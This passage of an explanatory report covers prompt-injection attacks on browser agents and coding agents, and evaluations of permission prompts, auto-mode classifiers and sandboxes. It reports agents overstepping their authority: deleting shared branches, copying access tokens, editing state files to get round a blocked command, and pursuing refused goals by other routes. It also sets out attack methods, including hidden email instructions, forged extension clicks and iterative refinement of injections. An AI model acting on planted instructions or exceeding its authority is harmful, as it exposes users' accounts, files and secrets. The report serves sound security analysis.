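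OpenAI's rule was not broken, but it applied only to a button, and a purchase can happen without anyone pressing that button. OpenAI could extend the rule to Rufus, but it cannot keep up with every assistant that shops add. Amazon is in a better position to prevent unapproved purchases through Rufus, for instance by asking customers to approve orders on their phones, though shoppers might dislike the extra step.

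Zenity reported both attacks on 11 January 2026, and on 17 February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described the findings as unpatched in August. According to Gulf News, OpenAI said it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and that the same protections applied to browsing in the newer ChatGPT app. Both accounts could be true, because the updates may have made the model and its classifiers harder to fool without removing any of the agent's abilities. Zenity's report doesn't include a retest after the updates. OpenAI had separately decided to close Atlas on 9 August, and moved its effort to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and to browsing in its desktop app.

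SecurityWeek also describes Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome, which began with an email containing invisible instructions. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, Claude loaded the attackers' code into the logged-in session. The code copied the inbox to their server and could share every file in the victim's Google Drive with them. The attack relied on Claude in Chrome's ability to run its own code inside web pages, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner had found in none of the other agents tested and considered the most dangerous ability an agent could have. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", a label for findings that a company does not treat as flaws needing a fix. SecurityWeek also lists Slack and X among the affected services, and says the agent read login codes for them from the victim's mail and passed them on.

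### Commands from the wrong sender

Claude in Chrome also has to check who is sending it commands. Anthropic's website needs to send the extension messages, for example to start a practice task for a new user, so the extension has to recognise that website.

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how the Claude browser extension's check on the source of prompts failed. The extension accepted prompts from any address ending in claude.ai and treated them as the user's words. One such address hosted a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, supplied by an outside company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the puzzle was still online, with a flaw that let another page run code inside it. A malicious website could load the old puzzle in an invisible frame and use the flaw to send Claude any prompt. The victim only had to visit the site. Koi, which sells tools for monitoring browser extensions,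 put the number of users at more than 3 million.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. Anthropic fixed it on 15 January with another hard rule, which made the extension accept messages only from the exact address of Anthropic's main site. Koi confirmed that its attack then failed. Anthropic later reopened the report so that Arkose would repair the puzzle too, which protected people with an older version of the extension.

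An exact address shows which site a message came from, but other extensions can run code on that site. In late April, the security firm LayerX showed that an extension could control Claude this way, a flaw it called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains why the firm Manifold Security found this insufficient. Three of the tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, and Claude starts a task when someone clicks a particular element on Anthropic's page. Another extension can create that element and fake the click. Browsers mark each click as real or generated by code, but Anthropic's extension didn't check.

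In the default mode, Claude still asks the user before it reads anything. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", it starts immediately. Manifold scored the severity at 7.7 out of 10 (high) in the default mode and 9.6 (critical) with that setting on. The attacker can't write the prompt, and a fixed request to read mail doesn't send mail by itself. But it does bring the inbox into Claude's context, where instructions in an email the attacker sent earlier could take control of Claude.

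Manifold proposes a one-line fix that rejects generated clicks. This hard rule is clearly worth adding, but an extension that can rewrite the page could presumably change which task a genuine button starts, and the user's real click would then pass the check. A better fix would have Claude show the task in its own panel, outside the page, and wait for the user to start it there.

Anthropic closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News found the flaw still present in version 1.0.80, from 7 July, and there was no patch as of 14 July. Manifold had also found that the panel skips all permission checks if its address contains a certain parameter. Anthropic treated this finding as informative because only the extension can currently build that address. Manifold would prefer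 that the panel never read its permissions from an address, which seems sensible given the trouble with prompt links.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that the weakness affects products beyond Anthropic's. In September, Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks on Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera's Neon browser and Claude in Chrome. In each product, a privileged part of the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the maker. The researchers' extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages, as ad blockers do, and one to alter network traffic. These let it insert its own code into the trusted page and send commands as if they came from the maker.

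What an attacker could do depended on the access each maker had given its assistant. In Chrome, the extension could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. In Comet, it could read files, take screenshots and control the agent. In Edge, Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could control the agent but not read files. Unit 42, the research group of security firm Palo Alto Networks, explains that a privileged assistant may let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July. Both fixes were browser updates and did not depend on the model behaving better. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave the Chrome flaw a severity score of 8.8, while the Edge flaw scored 4.2. The claims about Comet, Neon and Claude come only from Forever Security, and nobody has seen these attacks used on real victims.

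A malicious extension is a serious problem even without AI, so these findings matter to the extent that the assistant gives the extension more access than it already had. An extension allowed to change every page the user visits can already read her mail. One with access only to Anthropic's site normally can't, but Claude gives it a route to her Gmail. The findings about the camera in Chrome and the files in Comet also matter, because an ordinary extension can't reach either.

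### From the browser to the desktop

Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that runs commands on their computer. Gal Weizman, the Forever Security researcher behind BragJack, described in *ThisBash Escape* on 4 November 2026 how a browser extension could use Dispatch to escape the browser.

Any logged-in session on Anthropic's website could reach Dispatch, so an extension with control of that site could send instructions as the user. Weizman's extension sent Claude Desktop four prepared prompts directing it to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not know the package. The next prompt, written as if from the user, reassured it, and Claude installed the package. The package only opened Calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything.

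The permission prompts failed because they appeared on the website, where the extension could click "Allow" itself. Approval fatigue was irrelevant, since even a user who read every prompt carefully had no chance to review these. The extension could not have reached a prompt displayed by the desktop program on the computer that would run the command. Such a prompt would have made Dispatch somewhat less convenient, because people use it when they are away from that computer.

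The model's caution did not help much either. Claude was right to be suspicious of the package, but the only one it could ask was the attacker. A more careful model would probably have received more reassuring messages from the extension, unless it had refused outright. But a desktop agent that refuses to install unfamiliar packages for its real user would annoy programmers a lot.

Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October. In his November post, Weizman wrote that the retirement was under way and that the flaw would remain exploitable until it was complete. Removing a feature blocks attacks through that feature but not through others. He says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack because they let the web direct an agent on the user's machine. He promised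 details in a later post, so outsiders cannot yet judge that claim. Forever Security sells protection against malicious extensions and agents, and his post recommends that companies govern both.

### How often these attacks work

Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but give little idea of how often it succeeds. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not try to write effective instructions, and their simple ones failed on three of the four agents that could act on pages. No injection succeeded in Anthropic's July test, but that test covered its coding agent, so it does not show how Claude in Chrome handles a hostile web page or email.

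An average success rate also doesn't show whether any single wording works reliably, and Zenity showed how an attacker would find one that does. Its researchers set up one Google account for the attacker and one for the victim, then kept revising the invite until it worked reliably on Comet, whichever ordinary request the user made. A real attacker would finish this testing before contacting a victim. If one wording in a hundred works reliably and the attacker tries 300 independent guesses, the chance of finding at least one that works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

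Zenity points out that this trial and error is conspicuous, which gives makers a chance to detect it. They can easily notice an account that feeds its own agent hundreds of variations on the same hostile invite, if they are monitoring for it. An attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts, but that takes more money and effort.

### Bargury's criticism and the makers' replies

Bargury's team found more than 20 problems in products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In some cases, according to the Israeli business newspaper Calcalist, the attack could reach developer tools on the victim's machine and potentially take control of it. "This is not a bug we can patch away," Bargury told the newspaper. He argues that these products undo two decades of browser security and put users' accounts at risk of takeover, and that companies should think harder about how much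 access and freedom they give the agents.

Bargury's firm sells protection for agents, but the academic researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner reached much the same view. They recommend that people avoid agentic browsers for now. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said in a University of Washington summary.

The companies that make browser agents largely accept that their products are vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it would remain a problem for browser agents. It declined one report, accepted another and kept strengthening its classifiers. Perplexity reproduced Zenity's attack and blocked it. Anthropic repaired ShadowPrompt within three weeks but classed Zenity's findings as informative. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic calls AI that uses a browser inevitable and says that feedback from real use lets it build better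 classifiers and train safer models. Anthropic also has a hard rule that blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, including banks, but its examples don't include email, which most of these attacks target.

Bargury's remark is too strong for Comet, where a patch removed the route to local files. He seems to be right about WhatsApp, because an agent that is allowed to send messages for the user can send the wrong ones, and its maker can't remove that ability without removing the feature. Makers can more usefully limit how many sites an agent can reach for a single task. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Google already does something similar in Chrome, where "Agent Origin Sets" limit the agent to sites related to the task.

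Limiting the agent to sites relevant to its task could have stopped the WhatsApp attack, since signing up for the newsletter requires only X and the newsletter's site. The protection depends on who lists the allowed sites, and when. If the browser fixes the list from the user's request before the agent reads any page, planted text cannot add to it. If a model can extend the list during the task, an attacker can argue for adding WhatsApp, just as Zenity did with Atlas's check on sensitive sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Google decides which sites are relevant. The limit also does not prevent harm within one site. A user who asks for help with her mail has to let the agent into Gmail, which can contain a hostile email as well as her private ones.

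### What the user's habits change

An agent can only misuse accounts that are logged in. Zenity's attacks needed WhatsApp Web and Amazon to be logged in where the agent could use them, and most people never log out of either. Atlas let users run Agent Mode logged out, but the logged-in setting persisted, so someone who switched to it for one errand stayed exposed afterwards. A separate browser profile for the agent, with only the accounts it needs, limits the damage without making the user remember anything each time, though it would not have protected the files on a Comet user's disk.

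OpenAI warns that vague instructions make an injection easier, but precise ones did not prevent these attacks. Accepting one meeting and signing up for one newsletter are both very narrow requests. The planted text worked because it looked like a step in the task, and even a narrow task can have several steps. Narrow requests are still safer, mainly because the agent reads fewer pages.

The "Act without asking" setting has the clearest effect. When it is on, the forged click starts a task silently, and Claude also skips any approval it would have requested during an injection. The Hacker News advises users to turn it off and to review every extension that can read or change data on claude.ai. That review takes more effort than it seems, because many popular extensions ask for permission to change all websites, including Anthropic's. An extension that was harmless when installed can also change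 hands or receive a malicious update.

Using one account at home and at work matters most for ThisBash. Weizman describes an employee who signs in to a personal Claude account on a work laptop. A malicious extension on the employee's home computer can then run commands on the laptop, which holds the company's source code and passwords. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a malicious extension is 0.1% on the work laptop, because of the company's controls, and 3% on the home computer. Sharing the account raises the laptop's exposure from 0.1% to about 3.1% a year, and most of that risk comes from a computer the company's controls don't cover. The company can forbid personal accounts on work machines, and the ban will work better if employees get a work account that is just as good.

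## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on a programmer's own files. It reads and edits the code, runs the tests and repeats this until the task is finished. It does much of the work through the shell, the text interface for typing commands to a computer, so it can do almost anything the programmer could do at the keyboard. A browser agent can misuse the accounts that are open in the browser, but a coding agent can also delete files, install software and use any passwords or access keys stored on the machine.

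Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might do something harmful. It may be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misjudge how much an action will affect, follow planted instructions, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see models pursuing their own goals in practice. But it had logged cases of its agents being overeager, including deleting shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, copying an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal cluster, and trying to alter a live database.

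None of those incidents involved an attacker, but text planted by an attacker causes damage through the same kind of command. A permission prompt could in principle stop any such command, whatever led the model to propose it, provided the user reads the prompt.

### What users do with the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In March the company reported 93%. A high approval rate alone is little evidence of inattention, because most of the commands are harmless and an attentive person would approve those too. Anthropic compares this with users' responses to the plans that Claude sometimes presents before starting a task, 39% of which they reject. The gap suggests that people do read some of what the agent shows them. But the two rates do not measure the same kind of scrutiny, because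 a programmer may reject a safe plan if she wanted a different approach.

Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. An allow-rule lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written one for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. If both figures are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a very broad one.

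A rule that allows an interpreter to run without asking allows more than it appears to. If a rule allows every command beginning with "python", the agent can run any Python code, including code that deletes a home folder or uploads a password file. Users started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses the permission checks. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

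OpenAI saw the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside the company allowed all commands starting with "python". One user had a rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off. These users work for the company that makes the agent, so ignorance of the risk probably doesn't fully explain the habit.

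*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that gaps in user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the files, and a few reports fell into both groups. In one case, the agent asked to run a setup script, a request that looks routine but authorises anything the script contains. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, since few people write a report when nothing goes wrong.

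*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than trust. A history of approvals is therefore a weak reason to loosen a user's permissions. Several participants also complained that agents did more than they were asked to do, even while staying within the permitted folders. Prompts for single commands are badly suited to that problem, because each command may be acceptable even when the total is too much. When a user refuses a command, the agent normally looks for another way to reach the same goal, even if the user objected to the goal itself.

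### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, its automated replacement for the prompts, on the same commands.

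The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode, which uses a classifier to make its decisions, blocked it in 937 (89%). Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out how many commands both stopped, only one stopped, or neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
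| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks on every command would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, less than half their overall rate. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a tired person is a poor backup for it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue in a coding agent so far. Asking less often would help, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

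The setting is one possible explanation. The testers had no stake in the code, and a programmer would probably take more care with her own project, where a bad command could destroy a week's work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual, and dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious than the ones in the study. Even if programmers caught four times as many dangerous commands in their own projects as the testers did, they would still catch only about 54%.

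The figure for auto mode deserves a bit more suspicion because Anthropic paid for the study, makes the product and does not say how many different dangerous commands the vendor used. If the vendor repeated only ten commands across the testers, the 1,053 answers would be strong evidence about people but fairly weak evidence about the classifier, which would have faced only ten distinct cases.

### What browser warnings taught about habituation

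Security researchers studied habituation to web browser warnings long before coding agents existed. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, takes very little repetition. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned the brains of people looking at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling with later ones.

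The effect also shows up in behaviour. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in which users heeded permission warnings substantially less over three weeks. The decline was much slower for users whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and most of them still heeded the warnings at the end. Coding agents could vary their prompts in the same way, but a person who answers dozens or hundreds of prompts a day would presumably get used to the variations too, and a new colour scheme does not show which command is dangerous.

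Still, people do heed some warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reported on more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown to real users. People continued past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They more often ignored SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that its connection to a site is secure. Users continued past a third of these in Firefox and 70% in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*. The difference is probably due in part to how each browser designed its warnings. Users most often ignored the most common SSL error, which Akhawe and Felt took as a sign of fatigue.

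A browser shows a malware warning when it has a specific reason to suspect a page, so most people rarely see one. Claude Code's prompts appeared for ordinary commands throughout the day. They showed that the agent was asking to act, which the user already knew, but gave almost no information about the risk. The testers' 13.6% therefore seems to reflect a design that gave people little reason to pay attention, more than a general limit of human attention.

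Better approval prompts can reduce the number of unsafe requests people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested several prompt designs and measured how many of 120 unsafe requests participants approved. They approved 66 (55%) with a conventional prompt, 39 with a chronological log of what had happened, and 29 (24%) with a design that presented the same facts as the log in a form meant to bring out the consequences. Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the difference between the log and the consequence-based design could be chance. Participants also approved slightly fewer harmless requests with the consequence-based design, 86% against 92%.

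These participants were far more careful than Anthropic's testers, perhaps because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas a programmer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command. They still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests, even with the best prompt available. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, which technical users can judge but others typically cannot. It describes approval of whole plans as one way to ask less often, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. However, an agent can still run harmful commands while carrying out an approved plan.

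### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 as an option for people who would otherwise have turned the checks off. It works in this order:

1. When Claude Code reads a file, a web page or the output of a tool, a detector scans the text for planted instructions before the model receives it. If something looks suspicious, the detector adds a warning and passes the text on.
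2. When the model proposes an action, Claude Code compares it with a list of tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, and with the user's own allow-rules. It sets aside very broad rules, such as the ones for Python, for as long as auto mode is on.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without any further check. Anthropic's reasoning is that programmers can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.
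4. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, actions in outside services and changes beyond the project folder. A quick pass gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking.
5. If the quick pass flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time reasoning at length before it decides.
6. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When it runs unattended, with nobody to ask, it stops.

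The classifier is a language model, which in March was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the classifier's decision, and also removes everything the agent has read. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier receives the user's unrelated request and the command to send the passwords, but not the file.

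This is a sounder defence than role labels because planted text never reaches the classifier directly. An attacker can still influence which commands the agent proposes and try to make them look like part of the job. Planted text that gets into the user's own message, through a prompt link or a copied passage, would presumably reach the classifier too. The classifier also cannot see what the agent has read, so if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

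More than twenty default rules describe what to block, covering destroying or sending out data, weakening security settings, running code from untrusted sources and skipping the review of shared systems. By default the classifier trusts only the code repository the user is working in. It also interprets the user's requests narrowly, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. In August Anthropic added a category of actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside. It also made the classifier check whether the destination of a code upload is public, because the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes.

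### The error rates from March

Anthropic tested the full system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

The quick pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The longer examination removes most of those false alarms but also lets some dangerous actions through, which Anthropic accepted to keep the product usable. The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases. A standard calculation puts the true rate for actions of this sort between about 9% and 30%.

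In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

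A block goes back to the agent first because most blocks can be false alarms even when the classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose five of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier catches four. It will also block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten of its blocks are false alarms. If every block produced a prompt, users would learn to override the classifier just as they learned to approve everything else. Sending the block to the agent usually results in just one more attempt.

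In March Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched the checks off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The August study did not contradict this, but it suggested that very few people are that careful.

### The August tests

Besides the tester study, Anthropic offered three pieces of evidence when it made auto mode the default. One came from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the attacks that succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the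 miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement is a good sign because it can't be explained by tuning the classifier to the attacks Anthropic had seen, though Anthropic says the 7% should not be taken as the miss rate in real use.

The second was the prompt-injection test by Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models without auto mode or any other added safeguard. If that average covers the same three models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the drop from two to none could easily be chance.

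The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative about reviewers because that model was easier to fool. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time when it ran in Codex with full access and 5.8% of the time when Codex's automatic reviewer was on, a drop of about two-thirds. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and not against the newer models or auto mode, so a determined attacker would do better. It also supplied its own browser connection, which lacked the protections built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

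Anthropic's third piece of evidence came from real use in May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. It rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Among these sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

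Those are shares of flagged sessions, which are not a random sample. Suppose 1,000 manual sessions and 1,000 auto-mode sessions each contain six serious accidents, but the safety systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto-mode ones because auto mode leaves more small oddities in the record. The accident rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual mode and 2.4% for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their mode, and those who chose auto mode may have worked on different tasks. Without the total number of sessions in each group, this comparison is weak evidence.

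### What outsiders found

Independent researchers have tested auto mode at least twice, with less favourable results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for maintenance work with a clear aim but unclear limits, such as which systems to include or how much to remove. The requests led to 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

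Much of the shortfall came from the rule that lets the agent edit project files freely. The classifier does not check these edits, which made up more than a third of the 253 actions. When the proper command for a clean-up job was missing, the agent often edited the files that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect as the command. But the classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it checked, and wrongly blocked 32% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose hard cases. They tested the March version, which Anthropic later strengthened.

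| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Share of dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data theft, March | Anthropic | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks after strengthening, August | Apollo Research, for Anthropic | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August | Anthropic, through a vendor | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions, March | Anthropic | 17% |
| Deliberately vague requests, April | Ji and colleagues | 81% |

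The classifier's miss rate depends mostly on how obviously an action is wrong. It is low for commands that would be dangerous in almost any project and high for commands whose danger depends on what the user meant.

Auto mode also has trouble when a command's text doesn't show the harm it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code and its whole history in another, because a file in the project defines what the command does. A reviewer that reads only the command cannot tell the two cases apart. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode on, compared with 71.6% with no approval at all. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%.

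Those numbers probably understate the protection Anthropic's customers get. Wu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, as the agent and a small OpenAI model as the classifier. The runs without approval also used a different agent program, so some of the difference may have nothing to do with auto mode. The researchers were also promoting their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the project, reports what changed, and undoes the command if a reviewing model objects. When they replaced the classifier inside Claude Code with Caper and kept everything else the same, harm on the tasks with hidden damage fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. That comparison is fair, and it makes a convincing case that a command's effects are better evidence than its text. An attacker who knew about Caper could write a tool that behaves well on the first run, and the researchers did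 not test for that.

In August, security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code in auto mode to run his code in 60 to 80% of attempts, starting from a request to summarise a web page. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* notes that he ran each of three variants only five times, so the exact percentages mean little. Anthropic told him, in his paraphrase, that auto mode was "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". That is consistent with Anthropic's warning that auto mode does not eliminate risk, but it fits poorly with the claim that no attack had succeeded in testing.

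### The case for a sandbox

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day the feature launched, Willison (2026) objected that safeguards relying on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning that the same check can give different answers. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox, which enforces fixed limits. He also noted that the classifier's default exceptions let the agent install any software package the project already lists. If an attacker had taken over one of those packages, as happened to LiteLLM that same morning, the agent could install the compromised version without being blocked.

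The August figures only partly persuaded Willison (2026). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed to the 11% it would still let through. He worried more about planted instructions than about accidents. Stopping nine in ten accidents prevents most of their damage, but an attacker will look for the commands that get through.

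After Rehberger's demonstration, Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agreed with him that a sandbox was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. They recommend running unattended agents in an isolated environment, restricting which servers the agents can contact, monitoring them, and keeping home folders, access keys and cloud passwords out of their reach. The last recommendation applies the principle of least privilege to a programmer's laptop. Willison has since worked on a variant, the external sandbox pattern, in which the agent's code runs inside the sandbox and the agent itself stays outside.

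Anthropic agrees that sandboxes are safe and includes one in Claude Code, but it calls sandboxing "high-maintenance" because each new ability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. The objection is fair, since a programmer who has to adjust the sandbox five times a day may well switch it off, leaving her with neither protection.

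A sandbox also doesn't block harmful actions within its limits. An agent can still wreck the project it is working on or send data to any server on the approved list, which is how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of trusted domains. The sandbox limits the worst outcome, and the classifier makes harmful actions within those limits less frequent. The two work well together, and the stronger criticism of auto mode is that Anthropic made it the default without also making a sandbox the default.

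### How Codex handles the same choice

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex runs by default in a sandbox, with network access off and the operating system confining it, typically to the current project folder. Codex works without asking within those limits. It asks for approval when it needs to go beyond them, and the user is the default reviewer.

Since April 2026, users have been able to send those requests to Auto-review, a second Codex agent used only to approve or refuse them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that this changes who approves a request but not the sandbox's limits.

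| | Claude Code in auto mode | Codex by default | Codex with Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with no review | Reading, searching and edits in the project | Work inside the sandbox | Work inside the sandbox |
| Network requests | Classifier judges them | Off unless the user approves | Off unless the reviewer approves |
| Who reviews the rest | Classifier, then the user after repeated blocks | The user | A second agent, then the user after repeated refusals |

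Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overreaching actions. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when the test also included other kinds, such as deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says many of the extra misses were too minor to matter.

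OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review's reviewer into approving commands, and the company tells users not to treat Auto-review as a guarantee. It also warns that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, where its actions are not reviewed. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the damage in their tasks happens inside the project folder and would not have reached the reviewer.

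The sandbox makes Codex safer by default, but users can switch to a full-access mode that removes the limits on files and network access and, in its usual form, never asks for approval. Trębacz and colleagues say they built the reviewer because the restrictions frustrate users and push them towards that mode. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a configuration for its own employees that requires the sandbox, turns Auto-review on, allows known network destinations and asks for approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar one.

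### Auto mode as the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. People who had set a different default could be asked once whether they wanted to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the classifier's extra computing, which removed cost as a reason to turn auto mode off. Large companies and customers using Claude through cloud providers kept the choice for the time being so that their administrators could review the change. By 12 November auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs, programs built with Anthropic's developer kit, and the configuration for US health-data rules still started in manual mode.

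Auto mode is an improvement for the quarter of sessions that had started with permission checks off, but it may be worse for the few people who read every command. The evidence favours it for everyone in between, though estimates of the gain come mostly from Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic also benefits commercially when its agent stops less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

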